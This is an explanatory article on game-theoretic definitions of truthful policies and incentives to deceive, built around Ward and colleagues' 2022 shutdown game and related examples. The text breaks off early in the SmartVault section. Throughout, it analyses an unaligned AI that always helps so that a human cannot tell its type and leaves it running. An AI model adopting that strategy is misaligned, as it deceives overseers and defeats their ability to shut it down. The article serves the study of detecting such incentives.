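# Truthful policies and incentives to deceive in games between agents

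## The problem and the game theory it needs

Agents often have to act on facts that only another agent knows. An employer relies on an applicant's account of her skills, and a person who supervises an AI system relies largely on the behaviour they can observe. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, can be used to work out when the informed agent's behaviour reveals the fact, when it misleads, and whether the agent benefits from misleading. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) applied it to AI systems that might learn to deceive. They call a way of behaving truthful if the other agent, responding as well as it can, acts as though it had seen the fact itself, and they connect this to a formal notion of an incentive to deceive. Their running example, the shutdown game, is small enough to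 solve by hand.

### The shutdown game

An AI is either aligned with a human's preferences (V = 1) or not (V = -1), with equal chance. The AI observes which it is and the human does not. The AI moves first and either helps humans (D_S = 1) or does not (D_S = -1). The human sees this move and then either leaves the AI running (D_T = 1) or shuts it down (D_T = -1). The payoffs are:

- for the AI, V × D_S + 10 × D_T;
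- for the human, V × D_T.

The first term of the AI's payoff reflects its preference about helping. An aligned AI gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping, and the signs are reversed for an unaligned AI. The second term reflects the AI's preference for staying on, which is ten times as strong and the same for both kinds of AI. The human wants to keep an aligned AI and switch off an unaligned one. In this game, the human gains nothing from the help itself and uses it only as evidence about V.

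The AI is the *sender*, the agent whose behaviour may inform or mislead, and the human is the *receiver*, who acts on what it observes of that behaviour. (Ward and his co-authors call the receiver the target, hence the T.) A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for everything the agent may observe. The AI observes either V = 1 or V = -1 and has two possible moves after each, so it has four policies that involve no randomness. An agent's *expected utility* is its average payoff, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

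Suppose the AI plays honestly, so that D_S = V. The human can then infer the AI's type from its behaviour, and does best to copy the AI's move, leaving it running if it helps and shutting it down if it does not. An aligned AI earns 1 + 10 = 11 and an unaligned one earns 1 - 10 = -9, which averages to 1. The human always earns 1, the most the game allows.

Now hold the human's copying policy fixed and let the AI try all four of its own.

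| AI's policy, against a human who copies | AI if aligned | AI if unaligned | AI on average | Human on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: help only if aligned | 11 | -9 | 1 | 1 |
| Always help | 11 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Never help | -11 | -9 | -10 | 0 |
| Help only if unaligned | -11 | 9 | -1 | -1 |

Always helping earns the AI much more than honesty does, because an unaligned AI that helps loses 2 in taste (from 1 to -1) but gains 20 by staying on. Always helping is the AI's *best response* to copying. A best response is a policy that gives an agent its highest expected payoff, given the other agents' policies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. Always helping and copying form a Nash equilibrium, which Ward and his co-authors analyse. Honesty and copying do not, since the AI would do better by switching to always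 helping.

It is an equilibrium, but the human is indifferent between leaving the AI running and shutting it down. Because the AI always helps, the human learns nothing from seeing it help. The chance that the AI is aligned is still one half, and either choice earns the human 0 on average. Copying is therefore a best response to always helping, but so is any other policy. The AI also always helps in a range of other equilibria. If the human would shut down an unhelpful AI, the unaligned AI still prefers to help as long as the human leaves a helpful one running with a probability of at least 0.1. The human's average payoff is 0 in all of these equilibria.

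*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines a *separating* equilibrium as one in which each type of sender sends different signals, so that the receiver can infer the private information completely. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing. The terms also apply to policies, so an AI that plays honestly has a separating policy and one that always helps has a pooling policy. The shutdown game has no separating equilibrium, because an unaligned AI would gain by sending whichever signal marks an aligned one.

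There is also a continuous path from honest play to always helping. Let an aligned AI always help, and let an unaligned one help with probability r, so that r = 0 is honest play and r = 1 is always helping. Against a human who copies, the AI then expects 1 + 9r and the human expects 1 - r, so every small increase in r raises the AI's expected payoff. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given its effects, an AI that has helped is aligned with probability 1/(1 + r), which never falls below one half. An AI that has not helped is certainly unaligned. Copying therefore remains a best response all the way along the path, even though the human's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0. A training process that keeps adjusting the AI's policy towards higher reward would move it from honest play to always helping, without anyone programming it to deceive.

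### The game as a diagram

Ward and his co-authors state their definitions using graphs called multi-agent influence diagrams. Koller and Milch (2001) introduced these in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extending the influence diagrams that decision analysts use for a single decision-maker. The journal version, Koller and Milch (2003), has the same title. A diagram has chance nodes for variables that no agent chooses, decision nodes for the agents' choices, and utility nodes for their payoffs. Arrows into a chance or utility node show what its value depends on, and in the shutdown game these are causal links. Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what the agent can observe when it chooses.

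The shutdown game has five nodes: one chance node V, two decision nodes D_S and D_T, and two utility nodes U_S and U_T. Causal links run from V, D_S and D_T to the AI's payoff U_S, and from V and D_T to the human's payoff U_T. An information link runs from V to D_S because the AI observes its own type, and another runs from D_S to D_T because the human observes what the AI did. There is no link from V to D_T, so the human must decide without observing the AI's type.

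The graph specifies only what each agent knows and which variables depend on which. Adding the numbers (the even odds on V and the two payoff formulas) turns it into a multi-agent influence model, a term the 2022 paper takes from Hammond, Fox and colleagues' *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021). The model doesn't specify the policies, because the agents choose them. Once every agent has a policy, each decision node behaves like a chance node with known odds, so we can calculate the probability of every outcome.

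Games were traditionally drawn as trees that branch at every move. Koller and Milch moved away from trees mainly because of their size. In one of their examples, landowners along a new road each decide what to build, and with 34 landowners the tree has 3^68 endings. Koller and Milch used the structure of the diagram to find an equilibrium in about an hour and 21 minutes. The tree for the shutdown game has only eight endings, but the diagram is still useful there because it can show a change in what somebody knows by adding a single arrow. Adding an information link from V to D_T, with no other changes, gives the *informed game*, in which the human sees the AI's type directly. The definitions of truthfulness and deception both compare the receiver's behaviour in the original game with its behaviour in the informed game.

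Koller and Milch also analyzed a card game similar to the shutdown game. One player sees a card and decides whether to bet. The other sees only the bet and then decides whether to bet too. They point out that the second player also needs to know the rule behind the first player's decision, because without it the bet carries no definite information about the card. The same is true for the human in the shutdown game. Help from an honest AI proves that it is aligned, but the same act from an AI that always helps proves nothing. Truthfulness therefore has to be a property of the policy rather than of a single act of helping.

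### Why the definition rests on behaviour

In ordinary speech, to deceive people is to cause them to believe something false, often on purpose. None of the five nodes in the diagram represents a belief or an intention. An analyst can use Bayes' rule, as above, to calculate what a human who knew the AI's policy ought to believe after seeing it help. But that calculated belief is not part of the diagram, and a definition stated over the diagram can refer only to what is in it. Ward and colleagues therefore identify the receiver's beliefs by what the receiver does, so deception has to appear as a difference in D_T.

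Their second reason would hold even if the formalism were richer. Whether artificial agents have beliefs and intentions is contentious, and a definition that required them could not be applied until that dispute was settled. Their definition is instead *functional*, meaning that it refers only to the effects of behaviour. They took the idea partly from an earlier ordinary-language account by Kenton and colleagues (2021) in work on the alignment of language agents. A functional definition misses any false belief that never alters a decision. If the human in the shutdown game had some reason to keep the AI on regardless of its type, no policy of the AI's could count as deceiving the human about V, however wrong an impression it gave.

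The standard diagrams also assume that all the agents share correct beliefs about the game, about one another's beliefs, and so on without end, as Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) note in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. They illustrate what can happen otherwise with an AI under evaluation. The human can already see whether the AI's capabilities are high or low, and is testing whether the AI reports them truthfully. If it does, the human will deploy it. The AI mistakenly believes that the human cannot see its capabilities and will deploy it only if they appear low, so it always reports low capabilities. When they are in fact high, the human sees that the report is false and refuses to deploy the AI. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the actual game or of the game the AI believes it is playing. To model such cases, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward give each agent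 its own subjective diagram, nested inside the others'. The 2022 definitions have no such layers, so results based on them apply to agents who know which game they are in.

### Where the question came from

The oldest strand is the theory of signalling. Sobel traces it to Spence's model of education, in which able workers acquire degrees to set themselves apart from less able ones, and to Zahavi's account of signals among animals, such as a strong deer's outsized antlers. The shutdown game descends from a later example by Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. A man who is either weak or surly orders breakfast under the eye of somebody who would like to fight him, but only if he is weak. Weak men prefer quiche and surly men prefer beer, and neither kind wants a duel. Turn the weak man into an unaligned AI, beer into helping and the duel into a shutdown, and the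 result is very nearly the shutdown game. (A footnote by Ward and colleagues warns against confusing it with the off-switch game, a separate model.)

Signalling games tend to have too many equilibria, because the receiver may believe almost anything on seeing a move that nobody was supposed to make. *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes Cho and Kreps's breakfast game, which has two pooling equilibria. Everybody has beer in one and quiche in the other, and no duel takes place in either. Cho and Kreps proposed discarding the quiche equilibrium. In it, a weak man already has his favourite breakfast and no fight, so he could only lose by ordering beer, and an observer who sees beer should conclude that the man is surly. Economists call this test the *intuitive criterion*.

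The intuitive criterion shows that the deceptive equilibrium in the shutdown game does not depend on the human holding an unreasonable belief. The game has another equilibrium that does, in which no AI helps, and the human leaves unhelpful AIs running but would shut down a helpful one. The criterion rules this one out, since only an aligned AI could gain by starting to help. It keeps the deceptive equilibrium, in which every AI helps and the human copies. An aligned AI already earns its maximum of 11 there, so only an unaligned one could gain by refusing, and the human is right to treat a refusal as a sign that the AI is unaligned.

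A second strand of research concerns what an AI system's objective gives it reason to do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used single-agent causal diagrams to work out which parts of its environment a system has an incentive to observe and which to influence. Ward and his co-authors extended later work in this line to several agents, so that one agent could have an incentive to influence another's decision.

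The third strand is a worry that a system trained by trial and error towards an objective may learn to deceive because deception helps it reach that objective. The evidence that Ward and his co-authors cite for this is thin. They cite Lewis and colleagues (2017), who found that a negotiation agent learned to deceive through self-play (practising against copies of itself), although nobody had designed it to. They also cite the concern of Hubinger and colleagues (2019) that a learned system might perform well in training in order to pursue different goals once deployed. In 2022 that concern rested on argument rather than observation. The shutdown game can't be used to estimate how often either thing happens, but it does show that the incentive to deceive can exist with ordinary payoffs and a receiver who makes no mistakes.

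Anyone who wants a truthful sender then faces three tasks. The first is to test a policy by taking the AI's rule of behaviour as given and checking whether a receiver that responds to it as well as possible acts as it would in the informed game. The second is to test an equilibrium, where no agent wants to change its policy, by checking whether the sender has an incentive to deceive. The shutdown game fails both tests, which leaves the third task of changing the payoffs, what the human can observe, or the way the AI is trained. Ward and his co-authors ended their paper with a plan for such a change, a constraint on the AI's reward function that would remove the incentive to deceive from any game.

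## How to check whether a policy is truthful

We check whether a policy is truthful by comparing the receiver's decisions in the actual game with its decisions in the informed game. Which of those decisions must match depends on the exact definition of truthfulness.

### The definition

Write π_S for the sender's policy, π_-S for the policies of all the other agents, and π_-T for the policies of everyone except the receiver. D_T(π_S, π_-S) is the receiver's decision when the agents follow those policies, and D_T^V is its decision in the informed game. In Definition 7 of their 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues say that π_S truthfully signals V to D_T if, for every best response π_-S of the other agents,

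D_T(π_S, π_-S) = D_T^V(π_-T, π′_T)

for some policy π′_T that is a best response to π_-T in the informed game.

With two players, the formula is simpler because the receiver is the only other agent. For every best response π_T to the sender's policy, there must be some best response π′_T in the informed game such that D_T(π_S, π_T) = D_T^V(π_S, π′_T). In other words, any receiver that responds optimally by watching the sender must make the same decisions as some optimal receiver that also sees the fact.

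The sender's policy is the same on both sides of the equation, even if the sender would want to change it once the receiver could see the fact. The receiver chooses a new policy in the informed game. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) shows why it matters whether agents know about a change before they choose. In its example, a firm hires workers after seeing only whether they have a degree. If somebody secretly sends a worker to university, the firm interprets the degree as before, but if the firm knows that a lottery decides who goes, it ignores degrees. The receiver in the informed game is like the firm that knows about the lottery, because it chooses its policy knowing that it will see the fact.

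The two-player condition does not include the sender's payoffs, so a policy can be truthful even if no sender would want to play it, and untruthful even if the sender gains nothing from it. By contrast, the survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines a signal as deceptive only if it induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaler's favour.

### The procedure

1. Choose the fact V and the receiver's decision D_T. The fact must not depend on the decision, since nobody can observe a consequence of a choice before making it.
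2. Fix the sender's policy, including the probabilities of its actions if it randomises.
3. Find every best response of the other agents. If the receiver is the only one, use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each value of V is after each action of the sender, then list the decisions with the highest expected payoff.
4. Add an information link from V to D_T and find the receiver's best responses again. The sender's policy and all the payoffs stay as they were, and the receiver still sees the sender's action.
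5. Compare the decisions case by case, for every combination of chance outcomes that can occur. The policy is truthful if every best response from step 3 has at least one match among those from step 4.

With two players, a shortcut is to compare the receiver's highest expected payoffs in the actual game and the informed game. The policy is truthful if they are equal and untruthful if they are not. This follows from the proofs that Ward and colleagues give for their theorems, so long as seeing the fact doesn't itself change the receiver's payoff. The informed payoff is then never lower, because an informed receiver can ignore the fact and play as it would have without it. If the payoffs are equal, any best response in the actual game is also a best response in the informed game, so the receiver can make the same decisions in both. If the informed payoff is higher, no best response in the actual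 game can match one in the informed game, because the same decisions would earn the same payoff. Decision analysts call the difference between the payoffs the value of information, which here means the value of the fact to a receiver who has already watched the sender.

All of this is easy in a game with few outcomes. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, programmed a related check that goes through every possible setting of the chance variables. They warn that this exhaustive search might become intractable in larger, more realistic problems, where a program might have to sample the settings instead.

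### Three policies in the shutdown game

In the shutdown game, a human who sees the AI's type leaves an aligned AI running and shuts down an unaligned one, whatever the AI does. Informed play is therefore D_T = V, and it earns the human 1. (At one point the text of the 2022 paper has the informed human shutting down *aligned* AIs. This is a slip, as the formula D_T = V in the next sentence makes clear.)

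| AI's policy | Human's best response | Human's payoff | Informed human's payoff | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: D_S = V | Copy the AI's move | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Inverted: D_S = -V | Do the opposite | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Always help: D_S = 1 | Any policy | 0 | 1 | No |

Honest play passes because the human's only best response is to copy, which gives D_T = D_S = V.

Under the inverted policy, an aligned AI refuses to help and an unaligned one helps. A human who knows this rule will leave the AI running when it refuses and shut it down when it helps, so D_T = -D_S = V. An informed human would make the same decisions, so the policy passes. A human who kept copying would be wrong every time and earn -1, but copying is not a best response to this policy.

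The policy of always helping fails the truthfulness check. The human sees the same thing from both kinds of AI, so none of her many best responses can produce D_T = V.

The inverted policy passes because the test measures what a receiver can learn from the sender's behaviour, not what the signals literally mean. The diagram contains a node with two values, and swapping the labels "help" and "refuse" doesn't affect the test. An AI that said "yes" whenever the answer was no, and "no" whenever it was yes, would count as truthful for the same reason, though most people would call it a liar. This result holds only if the receiver knows and uses the rule, and the choice between this standard and others depends partly on the extent to which real receivers do so.

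The same calculation works for randomized policies. Suppose an aligned AI helps with probability a and an unaligned one with probability b. The human's highest expected payoff is then |a - b|. This equals the informed payoff of 1 only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0, so honest play and inverted play are the only truthful policies in the game. The test is all-or-nothing. An AI that plays honestly except that it helps in 1% of the cases where it is unaligned leaves the human with 0.99, and fails just as an AI that always helps does. The shortfall, 1 - |a - b|, measures how badly a policy fails, but Definition 7 does not use it.

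A sender can be truthful about a fact it does not know. In another example from Ward and colleagues, an AI in a nuclear command system can deliver an intelligence report to a human or withhold it, without having seen its contents. The report predicts an incoming attack with probability p. The human earns 1 for launching when the report predicts an attack or for holding back when it does not, and -1 otherwise. If the AI always delivers the report, the human earns 1, as an informed human would, so the policy is truthful. If the AI always withholds it, the human must act on p alone and earns |2p - 1| on average. With p = 0.9 that is 0.8, so withholding fails the test, even though the AI has said nothing false and concealed nothing it knew.

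### Ties, and why the definition has "every" on one side and "some" on the other

The definition requires each best response in the actual game to match at least one best response in the informed game. It doesn't require a match with all of them, because a receiver may be indifferent even when it knows everything. Suppose the shutdown game also has a neutral type of AI, with V = 0, and a third move that only neutral AIs make, and suppose the AI's policy reveals its type exactly. The human's payoff is still V × D_T, so she gets 0 from a neutral AI whether she leaves it running or shuts it down. Both choices are therefore best responses, in the actual game and in the informed one. A human who leaves neutral AIs running matches an informed human who does the same, but not one who shuts them down. If the definition required a match with every informed best response, this policy would fail even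 though it reveals everything.

The test requires every best response to match so that a policy does not pass merely because the receiver happened to break a tie in the right way. This requirement makes a difference only with three or more players, where the others' choices can affect whether the truth gets through. With two players, all of the receiver's best responses give it the same payoff, so either all of them match or none do.

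A tie therefore makes a policy fail only if knowing the fact would break the tie. The human facing an AI that always helps is indifferent, but she would have a clear preference if she knew the AI's type, so the policy fails. The human facing an AI that declares itself neutral would still be indifferent if she knew its type, so the tie doesn't make the policy fail.

Ties also arise after actions that the sender never takes. A best response maximises the average payoff, and an event that never happens adds nothing to the average, so the receiver's plan for it can be anything. In one equilibrium of Hammond and colleagues' hiring game, no worker goes to university, and the firm may plan to hire a graduate with any probability. These ties don't affect Definition 7, because it compares the decisions that the receiver actually makes rather than its full policies.

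In another equilibrium of the hiring game, the workers' policy is informative only some of the time. Workers are hard-working or lazy with equal chance. Half of the hard-working ones get a degree and none of the lazy ones do. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. A degree proves that a worker is hard-working, so the firm hires every graduate. Among the workers without degrees, one in three is hard-working, which leaves the firm indifferent between hiring and rejecting them. It hires four-fifths of them. On average the firm earns 0.5, whereas it would earn 1.5 if it could see each worker's temperament. The workers' policy therefore fails the test, even though one of its two signals is completely reliable. The firm does worse only when it sees no degree, so a test that looked only at graduates would miss the failure.

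### The mistake of comparing frequencies

Step 5 compares decisions case by case because comparing how often the receiver makes each decision overall can give wrong answers. Suppose half of all AIs are aligned, the AI always helps whether or not it is aligned, and the human tosses a fair coin to decide whether to leave it running. She leaves it running half the time, as would a human who knew whether the AI was aligned, but she makes the wrong decision in half of all cases.

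Checking every best response would expose this error, because always leaving the AI running is also a best response to the same policy and has a different frequency. But this check does not always work. Suppose the AI tries to play honestly but makes the wrong move 10% of the time, whatever its type. The human's only best response is then to copy. Here are the three situations side by side.

| Share of all cases | Human guesses, AI always helps | Human copies, AI errs 10% of the time | Informed human |
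|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, left running | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| Aligned, shut down | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Unaligned, left running | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Unaligned, shut down | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| **Left running overall** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

We can distinguish the three situations from the upper rows but not from the bottom row, because only the upper rows record the decision jointly with the fact. The human's payoffs are 0, 0.8 and 1, so the payoff shortcut also gives the right answer.

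The notation in the 2022 paper makes it easy to compare only frequencies by mistake. Ward and colleagues write D_T(π) for the probability distribution of the decision, which on its own is just the bottom row. But they also define the equals sign between two variables to mean that they are *almost surely equal*, so the probability that they differ is zero. Their examples need this second reading. In one, an AI reports on a diamond in a vault using coordinates too precise for the human to understand, and they note that any guess about the diamond then does as well as any other. They conclude that the AI has an incentive to deceive at every equilibrium. In one of those equilibria the human guesses by coin toss, and you would see no problem there if you compared only frequencies.

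But almost-sure equality is stricter than the test needs to be, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. The human who meets a self-declared neutral AI tosses a coin because she doesn't care, and an informed human might do the same. The two behave identically, but their coins will land differently half the time, so their decisions are not almost surely equal.

The footnote refers the reader to structural causal games, which Hammond and colleagues developed. These put all the randomness into hidden variables, one for each node, which determine everything else. An analyst can hold the hidden variables fixed and check whether the decision is the same in both games. This works well for chance events in the world. An agent's own randomising needs a further assumption, because typically infinitely many deterministic rules produce the same random behaviour, and which one is chosen can change the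 answer. By default, Hammond and colleagues treat an agent's randomising under one decision rule as independent of its randomising under another, which would allow its random choices in the two games to differ.

A simpler remedy is to compare how likely the receiver is to make each decision in each case, where a case is one combination of values for the fact and any other chance variable that affects the receiver's payoff. The two indifferent humans then match, but the human who guesses about an AI that always helps doesn't match the informed one.

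### Facts that do not matter to the receiver

If the receiver would do the same thing whatever the fact turned out to be, every policy is truthful about it. For example, suppose the human in the shutdown game gains an extra 2 from a running AI and loses 2 from a stopped one, so that her payoff is V × D_T + 2 × D_T. Leaving the AI running now earns her 3 if it is aligned and 1 if it is not, while stopping it earns her -3 if it is aligned and -1 if it is not. She therefore leaves it running whether or not she knows its type. The policy of always helping, which failed before, now passes, as would any other policy, so we can't infer how the AI behaves from the fact that it is truthful about its type.

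Sahbane and colleagues use a definition of belief that excludes such cases. Under this definition, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. Their example is a war game between a defender, who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and an attacker, who wants to attack only a weak defender. At equilibrium the defender always stands its ground, and the attacker never attacks. When the defender is weak, the attacker falsely believes it is strong, because it acts as it would against a strong defender and would have attacked had it seen the weakness. The defender's policy is also not truthful under Definition 7, because the attacker earns 0.9 and an informed attacker would earn 1. The human with the extra 2 has no belief about the AI's type under this definition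 of belief, because learning that the AI was unaligned would not change what she does.

Anyone who uses Definition 7 can guard against the problem at step 4 by checking whether the informed receiver's decisions vary with the fact. If they don't, a pass is no evidence that the policy is truthful.

The check has to use the sender's actual policy, because a fact can matter to the receiver even if it has no effect on the receiver's payoff. In a second game by Sahbane and colleagues, the receiver bets on a number X, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance, after the sender names a number. The sender also sees a variable Y, which is 1 in a tenth of cases and 0 otherwise. When Y is 1, the sender gains if the receiver bets one too high (counting 0 as the number after 2). Y has no effect on the receiver's payoff. If the sender always names X, knowing Y wouldn't help the receiver, so the policy passes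 the test for Y without revealing anything about it. But suppose the sender names X when Y is 0 and the next number up when Y is 1. The receiver's best response is still to bet on the number it hears, which is right 90% of the time. A receiver who could also see Y would know when to subtract one and would always be right, so this policy is untruthful about Y as well as X.

### One fact at a time

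Passing the check shows only that a policy is truthful about one fact, for one decision. Suppose the human in the shutdown game must also decide whether to give the AI a difficult task, which is worthwhile only if the AI is competent. If competence is independent of alignment, an AI that helps exactly when it is aligned is truthful about its alignment, but the human learns nothing about its competence.

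A policy can be truthful about each of two facts and still hide what the receiver needs to know. Suppose a plant has two sensors, each equally likely to read high or low, independently of the other. The operator should close a valve if the readings disagree, and earns 1 for the right decision and -1 for the wrong one. An AI sees both readings but always sends the same message, so the operator earns 0 on average. Seeing the first sensor would not help her, because the second would still be equally likely to agree or disagree with it. Her informed payoff is therefore 0, so the AI's policy is truthful about the first sensor and, by the same argument, about the second. Yet an operator who saw both readings would earn 1.

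The remedy is to test the two readings together as a single fact, and the AI fails that test. The joint test also covers each reading on its own. With two players, extra information that is free to observe can never lower the receiver's best payoff, so if seeing both readings would add nothing to what the operator learns from the AI, seeing only one would add nothing either. A policy that is truthful about a set of facts taken together is therefore truthful about each of them, but a policy that passes a separate test for each fact may still hide the combination. It makes sense to start from the receiver's decision, work out everything the best choice depends on, and take all of that together as V.

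## How to check whether an equilibrium contains an incentive to deceive

The truthfulness test applies to a given sender policy. To find out whether a sender has an incentive to deceive, we have to examine its policy at a Nash equilibrium. Ward and colleagues define this incentive in three stages, each adding a condition to the previous one.

### The three tests

1. *Influence incentive* (Definition 4). At an equilibrium π, agent i has an incentive to influence a variable W if it has some policy π′_i that is not a best response to the others, and W(π) ≠ W(π′_i, π′_-i) for every best response π′_-i of the others to π′_i. In words, W would have come out differently had the agent played that policy and the others responded to it.
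2. *Signalling incentive* (Definition 5). At π, the sender has an incentive to signal V to the receiver if it has an incentive to influence D_T at π, but has none at any equilibrium of the informed game.
3. *Deception incentive* (Definition 6). At π, the sender has an incentive to deceive the receiver about V if it has an incentive to signal V at π, and D_T(π) ≠ D_T^V(π_-T, π′_T) for every best response π′_T of the receiver in the informed game. In words, the receiver acts as no informed receiver would.

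Decisions are also compared case by case, and two count as different if they differ in at least one case that can occur. If the receiver makes several decisions, only one needs to meet the conditions.

In one equilibrium of the shutdown game, the AI always helps and the human copies. Honest play is not a best response to copying, because it earns the AI 1 instead of 10. If the AI played honestly, the human's best response would still be to copy, and she would shut down the unaligned AIs that she leaves running at the equilibrium. Her decision would change in half of all cases, so the AI has an incentive to influence it.

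Never helping would not establish this, even though it is also not a best response to copying, since it earns the AI -10. The human learns nothing from an AI that never helps, so one of her best responses is to leave every AI running, and she would then act just as she does at the equilibrium. The definition requires a difference under every best response so that a tie can't create an incentive by itself.

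The signalling test uses the informed game, where the human plays D_T = V whatever the AI does. No AI policy can change her decision, so the AI has no influence incentive at any equilibrium of the informed game. All its influence in the original game came from her not knowing V, so it has a signalling incentive there. The word "signalling" may mislead, because an AI that always helps conveys no information. Ward and colleagues point out that their definition also covers an incentive *not* to signal something.

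To test for an incentive to deceive, we compare the human's decisions in the two games. At the equilibrium she leaves every AI running, but if she knew each AI's type, she would shut down the unaligned ones. The AI therefore has an incentive to deceive her about its type.

The shutdown game has many other equilibria, and the AI has a deception incentive at all of them. The human could act as though she knew the AI's type only if its move revealed it, and the game has no separating equilibrium. Her decision therefore differs from V in some case at every equilibrium. It would equal V if the AI switched to either honest or inverted play, so the AI has an influence incentive unless both are best responses. That would require aligned and unaligned AIs to each be indifferent between helping and refusing. An aligned AI is indifferent only when refusing raises its chance of staying on by 0.1, and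 an unaligned AI is indifferent only when helping raises that chance by 0.1, so they can't both be indifferent.

### Why a truthful equilibrium contains no deception incentive

If the receiver already observes V whenever it makes a decision, no agent can have an incentive to signal V to it or to deceive it about V (Proposition 1 of the 2022 paper). The informed game is then identical to the original game, because the information link adds nothing. A signalling incentive would therefore require the sender to have an influence incentive at some equilibrium of this game and at no equilibrium of the same game, which is impossible.

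By Proposition 2, if receivers can't see the fact and the sender's policy at an equilibrium is truthful, the sender has no incentive to deceive at that equilibrium. The proof has three steps.

1. At an equilibrium, the other agents are playing best responses.
2. If the sender's policy is truthful, the receiver acts as some informed best response would under *every* best response of the others. This includes the policies they are playing at the equilibrium.
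3. A deception incentive requires the receiver to act at the equilibrium as *no* informed best response would. The sender therefore has none.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, because both definitions make the same comparison between the receiver's decisions in the two games. The proof does not use the conditions about influence and signalling. The result is still useful in practice, since anyone who has shown that an equilibrium policy is truthful can skip the three tests. Equivalently, a sender with a deception incentive is never playing a truthful policy.

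### When an untruthful equilibrium must contain one

The converse is harder to prove. An equilibrium policy might be untruthful even though the sender has no deception incentive. Theorem 1 shows that this can't happen in two-player games where the sender has a signalling incentive, so in those games the sender has a deception incentive exactly when its policy is not truthful. Proposition 2 proves one direction. For the other, suppose that the sender has a signalling incentive but no deception incentive.

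1. The last condition of the deception test must have failed, so the receiver acts at the equilibrium as some informed best response would.
2. The same decisions earn the same payoff. The receiver's equilibrium payoff is therefore the highest it could earn in the informed game.
3. By the payoff shortcut for two players, the sender's policy is then truthful.

A sender that has a signalling incentive and is not truthful must therefore have a deception incentive, so the shortcut also works as a test for deception. In a two-player game where the sender has a signalling incentive, it has a deception incentive if and only if the receiver would earn more in the informed game.

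The theorem fails without the signalling incentive. Suppose the AI in the shutdown game has a third move, sabotage. Whatever the AI's type, the human earns 1 by shutting it down after sabotage and -1 by leaving it running. After sabotage, the AI cares only about staying on, so its payoff is 10 × D_T. Always helping is still an equilibrium policy if the human leaves helpful AIs running and shuts down all others. She still earns 0, and would still earn 1 if she could see the AI's type. But an informed human would shut down even an aligned AI if it sabotaged, and would otherwise leave it running. This gives the AI an influence incentive in the informed game, so it fails the signalling test and has no deception incentive by definition. Adding sabotage therefore changes the result, even though no AI sabotages at the equilibrium and the human is as badly informed as before.

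Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where a sender's action can influence the receiver both by conveying a fact and in some other way, because they see no clear way to separate the two without modelling beliefs. A sender can therefore mislead the receiver without having a deception incentive under their definition, so an analyst who finds no such incentive should also run the truthfulness test.

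### How a third player breaks the equivalence

With three players, an untruthful policy and a signalling incentive no longer guarantee a deception incentive. Ward and colleagues explain why in a remark but give no example, so here is one. A machine is safe (V = 1) or faulty (V = -1) with equal chance. An inspector sees which it is and sends a report of 1 or -1 to a dispatcher. The dispatcher can forward the report to an operator or replace it with the result of a coin toss. The operator sees only what the dispatcher sends and either runs the machine (D_T = 1) or stops it (D_T = -1). The operator and the inspector both earn V × D_T, and the dispatcher always earns 0.

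Suppose the inspector reports honestly, the dispatcher forwards the report and the operator follows it. The inspector and the operator each earn 1, the most they can, and the dispatcher is indifferent, so this is an equilibrium. The tests give the following results.

- The inspector has an influence incentive. Always reporting "safe" would earn it 0 instead of 1, so it is not a best response. The operator would learn nothing about the machine, whatever the dispatcher did, and would make the wrong decision in half of all cases.
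- It also has a signalling incentive, since an operator who could see the machine's condition would always decide correctly and the inspector could not change that.
- It has no deception incentive, because the operator already decides correctly in every case.

Yet the inspector's honest policy does not meet the definition of truthful, even though nothing misleads the operator at the equilibrium. The definition requires the operator to act as though informed under every best response of the others. The dispatcher earns 0 whether or not it scrambles the report, so scrambling is also a best response. If the dispatcher scrambles, the operator has to guess and earns 0 on average.

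The two-player proof fails at step 3. The payoff shortcut relies on all of the receiver's best responses earning the same payoff, but the operator's payoff now also depends on the dispatcher. It is 1 if the dispatcher forwards the report and 0 if not.

Paying the dispatcher for the operator's correct decisions doesn't fix this. If the operator ignores every message and always runs the machine, the dispatcher still loses nothing by scrambling, even though it now wants the operator to decide correctly. If the dispatcher scrambles, the operator loses nothing by ignoring the messages. The two policies are best responses to each other, so the inspector's honest policy still fails.

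There is also an equilibrium in which the inspector is honest and the dispatcher scrambles. The operator has to guess, but nobody has an incentive to deceive it. The inspector earns 0 whatever it reports, so all its policies are best responses. Under Definition 4, an influence incentive requires a policy that isn't a best response, so the inspector has none. The same is true of the dispatcher. The tests concern what a single agent has reason to do, so a receiver can be badly informed even if no agent has an incentive to deceive it.

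### SmartVault: deception as a side effect

Unlike in the shutdown game, the AI gains nothing from the human's mistake in SmartVault, Ward and colleagues' game about a diamond in a vault. The diamond is there with probability 1/2, and the AI observes whether it is. The AI then either gives a precise prediction in coordinates that the human can't understand, which earns it 1, or says plainly whether the diamond is there, which earns it 0. The human then guesses whether the diamond is there and earns 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong.

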